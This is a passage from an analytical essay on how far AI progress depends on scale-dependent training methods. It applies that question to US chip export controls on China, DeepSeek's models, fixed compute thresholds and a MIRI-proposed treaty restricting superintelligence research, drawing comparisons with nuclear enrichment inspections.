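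$$\text{gain} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

If the old method needs $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs $2 \times 10^{20}$, the gain is 3.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from published results that better methods had made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where that gain came from. They started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. In small transformers, they replaced the optimizer, the activation function, the way the network encodes word order and a few other parts with older versions.

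Most of these changes had a gain below 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing older networks with the transformer, gives 21.7, but all the changes together yielded only 7.9. This would happen if, for example, two changes fixed the same weakness, leaving less for the second to fix. Even with generous estimates from other papers for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the team's total was about 76, far below 22,000.

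The missing gain might come from scale-dependent methods, whose advantage grows with compute. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the recurrent design that led language modelling before 2017. They trained both on the same web text in a range of small sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. After they subtracted the unavoidable loss $E$, both designs followed a power law in compute $C$:

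$$L - E = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The team measured $\alpha$, which determines how fast the rest of the loss falls, as 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute each design needs for the same performance:

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}} \propto \left(C_{\text{transformer}}\right)^{0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx \left(C_{\text{transformer}}\right)^{0.39}$$

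An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the avoidable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. According to the fitted curves, a transformer reaches these two targets with about $10^{15}$ and $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, both tiny amounts. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

The team also trained a transformer with four of its parts changed back to early versions. Its $\alpha$ was 0.089, close to the modern 0.093, so the improvements to the transformer since 2017 seem to help by about the same factor at every size. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023:

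| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data (the Chinchilla correction) | 3.7 | 16% |
| All changes with a fixed gain | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Successive gains multiply, so a fair way to divide the credit is in proportion to their logarithms. The transformer's share is $\ln 352 / \ln 3360 = 5.86/8.12$, or 72%. The first two changes, both scale-dependent, together account for 88%.

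On these figures, Barnett's limits would have allowed the most important discovery, the transformer. It needed far less compute than either limit, while the Chinchilla experiments used about 50 times as much compute as GPT-2. Most of the other familiar innovations in the half that remained possible, such as RMS norm and SwiGLU, each brought only a small gain.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

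The figure of 352 is extrapolated from experiments that used at most about $10^{18}$ FLOP, so it is accurate only if the curves hold over a further ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls an earlier version of this step "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". In that version, the total was above 20,000 at $10^{23}$ FLOP, in line with the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The revised total of 3,360 at 2023 compute is lower than that estimate by a factor of 6.5.

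Small errors in $\alpha$ have a large effect over such a long extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two values of $\alpha$ by 25%, keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every case.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. However, the team searched for the best learning rate for each design separately and checked that networks with two LSTM layers did worse than those with one. Its estimate of the gap at 2017 compute levels, 77, is also close to the 60 that Ho and colleagues found by a different method.

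Scale would matter more if Gundlach and colleagues used a larger gain for mixtures of experts, which they treat as a fixed gain of 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, cites two papers that found larger gains. One found a gain of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, and both gains were still growing with compute. Replacing the 2 with a 7 would raise the total to about 11,800 and the scale-dependent share to 97%.

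I think the direction of the result is fairly secure, but its size is not. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew almost fourfold within or close to the range of the experiments. Nobody has trained an LSTM with $10^{22}$ FLOP to check whether the advantage would reach a factor of several hundred.

### Sorting innovations by their need for scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago, had already divided innovations into two groups. Compute-independent innovations help by a similar factor at every model size, while compute-dependent ones do little for small models, or even harm them, but help large models a lot. Epoch AI published a summary by one of the team, Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*.

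The team used published results to estimate gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixtures of experts, both of which it classed as compute-dependent. It estimated gains of only about 1.7 for two compute-independent changes, layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers in a network within range) and rotary position encoding (which marks the order of words). It then trained small copies of GPT-2 in two sizes, changing one thing at a time. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

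| Change | Type | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing one set of keys and values among several attention operations, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both made the smaller model worse and had almost no net effect on the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues think this is the pattern to expect from compute-dependent methods.

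The experiment only modestly supports their classification. The larger model had only about twice as many parameters as the smaller one, and neither dependent method showed a gain above 1. The gains from the supposedly independent changes also fell, and their combined gain almost halved. If the gains kept falling at that rate, they would soon disappear.

There also seems to be an error in the results. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and the ordinary version 3.542. By the team's definition, a method that reaches a lower final loss than the ordinary version must have a gain of at least 1, so the reported gain of 0.96 and the reported losses can't both be right. If the losses are right, sparse attention did improve on the ordinary version at the larger size, which would be better evidence for the team's view than the gain it reported.

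Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate". For the transformer, this is hard to reconcile with the team's evidence. The lower estimate of 20 comes from the original translation experiments. The best earlier system for translating English into French had used $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and the smaller transformer matched it with $3.3 \times 10^{18}$, which an H100 could do in about an hour. The transformer became more valuable with scale, but it already needed far less compute than its predecessors in an experiment that a university group could have run.

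### How a scale-dependent method looks in small trials

Other methods could be harder to recognise. Suppose that a new method has a gain of 2 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, about a day's work for one H100, and a gain of 50 at $10^{26}$ FLOP, which only a few companies can afford. If the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it follows

$$g(C) = 2 \times \left(\frac{C}{10^{20}}\right)^{0.233}$$

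because $10^{0.233 \times 6} = 25$. Compare it with a rival method that has a fixed gain of 3:

| Compute of the trial (FLOP) | Gain of the new method | Gain of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 0.7 | 3 |
| $10^{19}$ | 1.2 | 3 |
| $10^{20}$ | 2 | 3 |
| $10^{21}$ | 3.4 | 3 |
| $10^{23}$ | 10 | 3 |
| $10^{26}$ | 50 | 3 |

A laboratory that can't go beyond $10^{20}$ FLOP will prefer the rival method in every trial it runs. In its smallest trials, the new method makes results worse. The new method overtakes the rival at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, which is only six times the laboratory's limit.

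Even the gain of 2 is easy to miss. With an $\alpha$ of about 0.09, halving the compute needed is equivalent to lowering the avoidable loss by 6% for the same compute. A poorly chosen learning rate could easily cancel out that improvement, and researchers have usually spent far longer tuning the old method than the new one. At $10^{26}$ FLOP, a gain of 50 lowers the avoidable loss by about 30%, which would be noticeable even if the new method were tuned quite badly.

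A more careful laboratory would look at the trend. Gains of 0.7, 1.2 and 2 over three sizes suggest a method that improves with scale, and a straight line through their logarithms predicts a gain of 50 at $10^{26}$ FLOP. But if each measured gain is typically off by 20%, the prediction is typically off by a factor of 2.5, so anything from 20 to 125 would be unsurprising. The line might also bend somewhere in the six untested orders of magnitude. The laboratory would have good reason to ask for a larger trial, but it couldn't promise a particular result. It would also have to test every idea on its list at several sizes, including those that looked harmful at first.

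The Chinchilla correction followed a similar pattern. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula by which balancing model size and data correctly gave a gain of only 1.2 times at $10^{20}$ FLOP, but 3.4 times at $10^{22}$ and about 7 times at $10^{23}$. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the error lasted until 2022 partly because it mattered little before training runs became huge, and partly because finding it took many expensive runs.

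Small trials can also make a method look too good. A paper cited by Forethought found that filtering out poor training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A small laboratory may therefore pursue methods that won't work at large scale, as well as discard some that would.

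### Inventing a method and showing its value

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measure different stages. Barnett measured the compute used in the paper that introduced each innovation. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much the innovations helped years later, in much larger models. A method can take little compute to invent, yet provide most of its benefit only at a scale its inventors can't reach. The transformer took $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to introduce, and its estimated advantage over LSTMs has since grown several times over as models have become larger.

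This is also why they disagree about limits on compute. Barnett expects limits to do little because many discoveries would still happen. Gundlach and colleagues think limits could slow progress substantially, because researchers would benefit less from existing methods and might fail to recognise new ones. A limit could therefore leave the number of new ideas almost unchanged but make them much less useful.

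The methods that matter most for a small group are those that don't help, or even hurt, at small scale. One was DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, which failed on the company's smaller models. Gundlach and colleagues say there may be others, but nobody knows how common they are, because researchers usually don't publish a method that fails a small trial or test it at a larger scale. All three studies also leave out reinforcement learning for reasoning. Forethought thinks the benefits of such reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

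Tom Davidson, a researcher quoted by Josephson, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that progress in methods hasn't slowed even though few organisations can now afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a trial on a few hundred H100s now counts as small for a leading company but is beyond most universities, and that it may be large enough to show which methods improve with scale. Barnett's 2024 innovations fit this reply, since all used more compute than GPT-2 but most used far less than that year's largest models.

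### What this means for foresight

If most of the gain comes from scale-dependent methods, researchers with large computers need less foresight. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, instead of 1,000 for a well-built one, and somebody would notice. As compute grows, a scale-dependent method's advantage becomes too large for poor tuning to hide, so a company can find the method by testing many ideas, even if it is bad at predicting which will work.

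A small group needs more foresight than a large one to find the same method, because it has to believe in a method that its own experiments don't yet support, as advocates of neural networks did in the 1990s. Forecasters who look only for new ideas would also miss old ones that become important once computers are large enough.

Scale-dependent methods can also distort forecasts of progress. Suppose researchers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. Their methods would appear to improve every year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this apparent improvement would be about 63% a year if compute grew at its historical rate. There would be no improvement when measured against an ordinary transformer of the same size. The apparent improvement would stop if compute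 stopped growing, but a forecaster who attributed it to a steady supply of new ideas would expect it to continue.

### Who profits

When a scale-dependent method becomes public, the organisations with the most compute gain the most from it. In the example above, the small laboratory gets the equivalent of twice its compute and the large company gets the equivalent of 50 times its own. The company's effective advantage therefore grows from a million times the laboratory's compute to 25 million times. Even if the laboratory invented the method, it has to find a partner with large computers to get most of the benefit.

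The transformer is a less extreme case, because small groups gained a lot from it too. The early transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows about 2.1-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, so the same architecture's advantage would have been about 20 times larger at GPT-4's scale, if the trend continues that far. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone limited to $10^{16}$ FLOP, all the improvements in methods over a decade may have amounted to a factor of only about 20, while chips improved by a factor of about 32 in the same period.

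Small groups may do better by improving training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with different combinations of datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP per run. They scored each model on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Newer data gave a gain of 12.0, while newer recipes gave only 3.7. All the recipes were transformers, so the 3.7 excludes any gain from the switch from LSTMs. It is consistent with the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues found for later changes.

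Patel and Han warn that many of the model improvements were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't reveal. They also expect careful data selection to matter less for larger models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. If they are right, the improvements a small group is best placed to find are the ones that most help other small groups.

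## Chip controls and a proposed ban on superintelligence research

A government that wants to limit who builds advanced AI can restrict chips, research or both. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which can hold China back only if advanced AI needs a lot of them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed a treaty that would limit chips in every country and forbid much AI research. One reason they give for the research ban is that someone might find a method that needs fewer chips.

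### How the chip controls work

Chips suit this kind of control because so few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The US also requires licences for chips made abroad with American technology, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rules by ordering from Taiwan.

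The rules define a controlled chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The original test also included how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the controlled chips but had slower links. In October 2023 officials dropped link speed from the test and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the new limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a controlled one.

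The government has since both loosened and tightened the rules. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, officials review exports to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. Previously, they presumed they would refuse these exports. China may receive at most half as many units of a given chip as US customers do, and an independent laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are still barred.

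The next change concerned rented computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rules covered chips sent to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but didn't expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then bought large numbers of chips and served Chinese customers remotely. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026.

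A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China or a few other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knew it needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already abroad can also need authorisation if their use changes.

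Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s. At half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, these chips would do about $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, in 46 days, but a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take more than four years. A data centre just under the limit could therefore support a developer as efficient as DeepSeek, but not one that needed as much compute as the largest American models.

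### DeepSeek and the Chinese lag

DeepSeek trained V3, the model from which it made R1, on 2,048 H800s. It said the final run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. When R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, many people concluded that the chip controls had failed. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) reports that another Chinese company, 01.AI, had already claimed to have spent $3 million training a model that users rated level with an early GPT-4o. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $80 million to $100 million.

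Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers are defeating the controls by making their algorithms and the way they run finished models more efficient, so chips are not a permanent bottleneck. It attributes DeepSeek's low costs to better use of memory and to computer-generated training data. But it accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute.

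The other reading is that chip shortages still hold Chinese companies back, and efficiency only reduces the effect. Amodei argued this in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, saying that V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older and that its cost was roughly on trend. His company competes with DeepSeek and favours strict controls, but DeepSeek has said much the same. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025 the company wrote that V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had trained with less compute.

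The comparison with GPT-4's cost makes DeepSeek look more exceptional than it was, because costs were falling for everyone. Training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and it came out 21 months before V3. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, matching GPT-4 at the end of 2024 should have taken about $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, almost exactly what DeepSeek used. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat this trend, but by much less than the difference in cost suggests.

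V3 is also weak evidence that a company can do without advanced chips, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which were advanced chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Later models are even harder to use as evidence. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, enforcement failed, and the companies' success is little evidence of whether advanced AI needs advanced chips.

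Most estimates put the lag at well under two years. In January 2025 Hampton cited estimates that China was as little as 18 months behind. Later that year, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if American companies stopped. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks, found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

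Nobody knows how long the lag would be without the controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that by the end of 2025 the US would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, about a threefold gap, and that the American chips would be better. If methods improve threefold a year, having a third of a rival's compute would by itself put a company roughly a year behind. The measured lag is shorter. A plausible reason from CSIS is that China doesn't need to match the American total if it can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory.

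CSIS expects this to get harder, because pooling older and smuggled chips won't be enough if the largest models need millions of chips each by 2030. But it also warns that the heavy use of compute is not inevitable, since transformers became dominant partly because they suited the available chips. A Chinese developer short of chips has more reason than an American one to look for a design that needs fewer. However, Hampton describes how the shortage held back one Chinese laboratory, which had techniques similar to those of OpenAI's video generator Sora but only enough compute to apply them to clips a few seconds long.

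### Fixed thresholds and falling compute needs

Many proposed rules apply only above a fixed amount of training compute. A US rule of January 2025, for example, would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models trained with $10^{26}$ operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The November 2026 rule abolished it. As methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold catches less and less. If a capability takes $C_0$ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year, then after $t$ years it takes

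$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^t}$$

The MIRI proposal would forbid training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. The table applies the formula to a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today. The third column assumes that chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their top speed, as Scher and colleagues do.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after five years (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Years until $10^{24}$ FLOP is enough |
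|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | 8 years | 7.2 |
| 3 times | $4 \times 10^{23}$ | 10 months | 4.2 |
| 4 times | $10^{23}$ | 10 weeks | 3.3 |
| 6 times | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 9 days | 2.6 |

These rates all come from published estimates. Scher and colleagues use 3 times a year, based on the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed halved about every eight months. That study's uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Amodei guessed about 4 in his essay on DeepSeek. Epoch AI's researchers got about 6 in 2025 when they measured progress by scores on many benchmarks. The lowest figure is the product of Patel and Han's gains from newer data and newer recipes, spread over the six years they studied.

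Depending on the rate, the same threshold could remain effective for seven years or for less than three. Limiting compute might also slow the fall, because scale-dependent methods help less in smaller runs.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also set the limit at $10^{24}$ FLOP, to be reviewed at least once a year because he expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time. Scher and colleagues proposed the same limit two years later. If methods had become three times as efficient each year in between, a training run at the limit in 2025 would have matched a 2023 run that used nine times as much compute.

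Lowering the threshold each year works for a while, but each reduction adds more computers to monitor. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

Falling compute needs weaken export controls less if the purpose is to keep China behind the US, because American companies can use better methods too and have more chips to run them on. As Hampton points out, falling compute needs matter much more if the purpose is to keep China from ever reaching a certain ability. A chip shortage can delay China, but every improvement in methods shortens the delay.

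### The proposed agreement

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They define it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can say in advance how much compute that would take, so they set their limits below the level of the best models of 2025:

| Training run | Rule |
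|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring, with approved techniques only |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Forbidden |

The proposal would require owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to keep them in declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. That many chips could perform $10^{22}$ FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach $10^{24}$.

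Scher and colleagues propose restricting research partly because compute needs are steadily falling. They also worry about sudden jumps like the transformer, and about methods outside deep learning, which they expect to need far less compute. They say that limits on chips would not be "robust to their success". Barnett, who found that about half of the pretraining innovations he studied were possible under a tight limit on compute, co-wrote the proposal.

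The ban would cover research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of training it on scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would sort restricted research into work that may continue under supervision and work that is forbidden. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the forbidden work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

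To check the limits on chips, countries would have 120 days to declare where their large clusters are. Inspectors would monitor the declared sites with cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and intelligence agencies would look for undeclared clusters. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running it does, so connecting chips with slow cables could make it hard to train large models while still letting companies serve users.

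Research leaves less to inspect than chips do. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, keeping track of where they work, placing auditors in some organisations, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check the code of medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar techniques, which would be a sign of forbidden research.

### Objections to the agreement

The authors acknowledge that smaller projects are harder to police. They think a data centre with 10,000 AI chips is probably easy to find, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. But millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI, and a new approach "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". The research ban would therefore be weakest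 against such an approach, which the chip limits would also miss.

The inspection rules have a weakness that would be easier to avoid. Every member of the governing council would have to agree to a surprise inspection of a suspected site. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a three-quarters vote of its council to stop one. Each country's intelligence services could still find violations, but neither country could insist on entering a suspected site.

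The proposal also relied on the AI systems of August 2025 being too weak for their use to speed up AI research much. If Anthropic and OpenAI are right about how much research their agents now do, inspectors would need to know how people are using existing models as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues consider the use of existing models much harder to verify.

The ban would also restrict scientists' freedom to work and publish. The proposal calls such restrictions normally a bad idea but cites American precedents for them. One is a law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, though the courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional. Another is the treatment of encryption software as a weapon under export law until 1996. This precedent is discouraging, because Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program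 PGP in 1991 and it spread around the world while the restrictions were still in force.

Even willing regulators might not recognise the research they needed to stop. Google's researchers introduced the transformer as a better way to translate, so regulators would probably have treated it as research on an application. The experiments were also far below every threshold in the proposal. The proposal would let officials restrict other approaches, including brain-inspired AI, if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. But according to Byrnes, a brain-like method would look unimpressive until it was almost finished. Officials could restrict every unconventional approach from the start, but that would do much more harm to science.

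Others may object that the agreement would give too much power to two governments. Either could veto the technical body's decisions, and together they would decide what research counts as dangerous and could recommend action against countries that broke the rules. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply is strongest if superintelligence is near and controllable. If it is far away, people would live under the restrictions for decades to avoid a danger that might not have arisen in that time.

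### What uranium inspectors had to watch

Nuclear inspectors have long had to deal with a capability that people can build in several ways. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily, while a weapon usually needs about 90%. Enrichment plants separate it from the slightly heavier uranium-238 in repeated stages. If each stage multiplies the ratio of the two forms by a factor $s$, the minimum number of stages is

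$$n = \frac{\ln(R_{\text{end}}/R_{\text{start}})}{\ln s} = \frac{\ln(9/0.00725)}{\ln s} \approx \frac{7.1}{\ln s}$$

where $R$ is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. The factor for lasers is a published estimate, since the details are secret.

| Method | Factor per stage | Minimum stages | What could give a plant away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 1.0043 | 1,660 | Vast buildings and power lines |
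| Centrifuges | 1.3 | 27 | Purchases of special parts, traces of uranium, informers |
| Lasers | 2 to 20 | 3 to 11 | Specialised lasers and the people who build them |

In gaseous diffusion, uranium gas is pumped through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. The wartime American plant at Oak Ridge was about half a mile long and needed enormous amounts of electricity, so a rival could hardly hide a plant like it. In 1958 American analysts used a magazine photograph of a control room in the Urals to work out how much power the Soviet nuclear sites were getting.

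Centrifuges spin the gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall. They need about a fiftieth of the electricity, so a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on roughly as much power as two dozen American homes use. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Because looking for large buildings was no longer enough, governments began to track purchases of strong steel and of the electronics that control a centrifuge's speed, and inspectors took dust samples that could reveal traces of enriched uranium.

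Lasers can separate the two forms of uranium because each absorbs slightly different colours of light. In 2000, South Korean scientists enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium this way without telling inspectors, who learned of it in 2004. No country is known to have made a bomb with laser-enriched uranium, so a method that looks alarming in theory may stay difficult in practice for decades.

Old methods can surprise inspectors too. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had been building calutrons, machines that separate uranium with magnets. Hardly anyone was looking for calutrons, because the Americans had used them in the Second World War and then abandoned them as inefficient. Iraq could accept an inefficient method if it worked and escaped notice.

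All these methods need uranium, so inspectors can follow the material from the mine onwards whichever method a country uses. Chips can serve the same purpose in AI as long as every workable method needs a lot of them. Governments also had decades to adapt to the change from diffusion to centrifuges, but if the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, it will fall by the same factor of 50 in less than four years.

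### Few routes or many

The number of workable methods affects how likely a control is to fail. Suppose that each unexplored route to advanced AI has a 5% chance of both working and escaping a limit on chips. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ routes escapes is

$$P = 1 - 0.95^n$$

The risk is about 10% with two routes, 40% with ten, and 64% with twenty. To bring the risk from twenty routes back down to 10%, regulators would have to cut the risk from each to about 0.5%.

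A second, separate control helps, but not enough to make up for a large number of routes. If a research ban stopped half of the methods that escaped the limit on chips, each route's chance of success would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance that at least one of twenty routes succeeds would fall from 64% to 40%. Chatham House similarly recommends combining limits on chips with limits on who can use powerful models and rent compute.

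The twenty routes are probably not independent, because they may succeed or fail for the same reason. Perhaps any system that learns as much as a person needs a great deal of compute, and none of the routes would escape the chip controls. Or perhaps many methods could learn that much with little compute, through a principle nobody has yet understood. If there were a 5% chance of this, and it would let all twenty routes escape, the total risk would be only 5%. But regulators who discovered the problem would then have to deal with twenty methods at once.

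How much warning regulators get depends on whether anyone can foresee the methods:

| | Methods people can foresee | Methods people can't foresee |
|---|---|---|
| **Few workable routes** | Regulators know what to restrict, and whoever controls the necessary parts gains great power | Controls hold only if the unknown method needs something already restricted, and its discoverer may have no rival |
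| **Many workable routes** | Regulators can restrict each route, but at a growing cost | Some route will probably escape, but others may soon find their own |

Chip controls work best when there are few workable routes to AGI and people can foresee them. If all the routes need the same chips, the US can hold back every Chinese developer by restricting a single product. The same conditions concentrate power among a handful of companies and governments. A country that can't buy from TSMC or use ASML's machines has no other way to build advanced AI, so it depends on those who can grant access. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would share control over that access. More workable routes would weaken their control, but would also give reckless developers more ways around a ban.

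If there are many foreseeable routes to AGI, regulators face a problem like the one nuclear inspectors faced after centrifuges spread. They can list the methods and watch for signs of each, but each added method means more inspections and more restrictions on legitimate work. The list also has to include methods that most researchers have abandoned, as the Iraqi calutrons showed.

An unforeseeable method gives an advantage to whoever finds it and keeps it secret, because regulators can't name it in a rule and rivals don't know to look for it. CSIS expects China to hide important advances and thinks the US might not learn of them for one or two years. That delay could matter a great deal if only one method works, but if many do, a rival might catch up using a different method.

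Even if a developer keeps a method secret, others may work it out once they see the result, as happened when DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within months. A developer who wanted to stay ahead with an unforeseen method would therefore have to hide both how it worked and what it could do. Hiding what it could do would mean giving up customers and revenue, which a government laboratory can afford more easily than a company. The Wrights made a similar choice when they stopped flying in 1905 while they looked for buyers.
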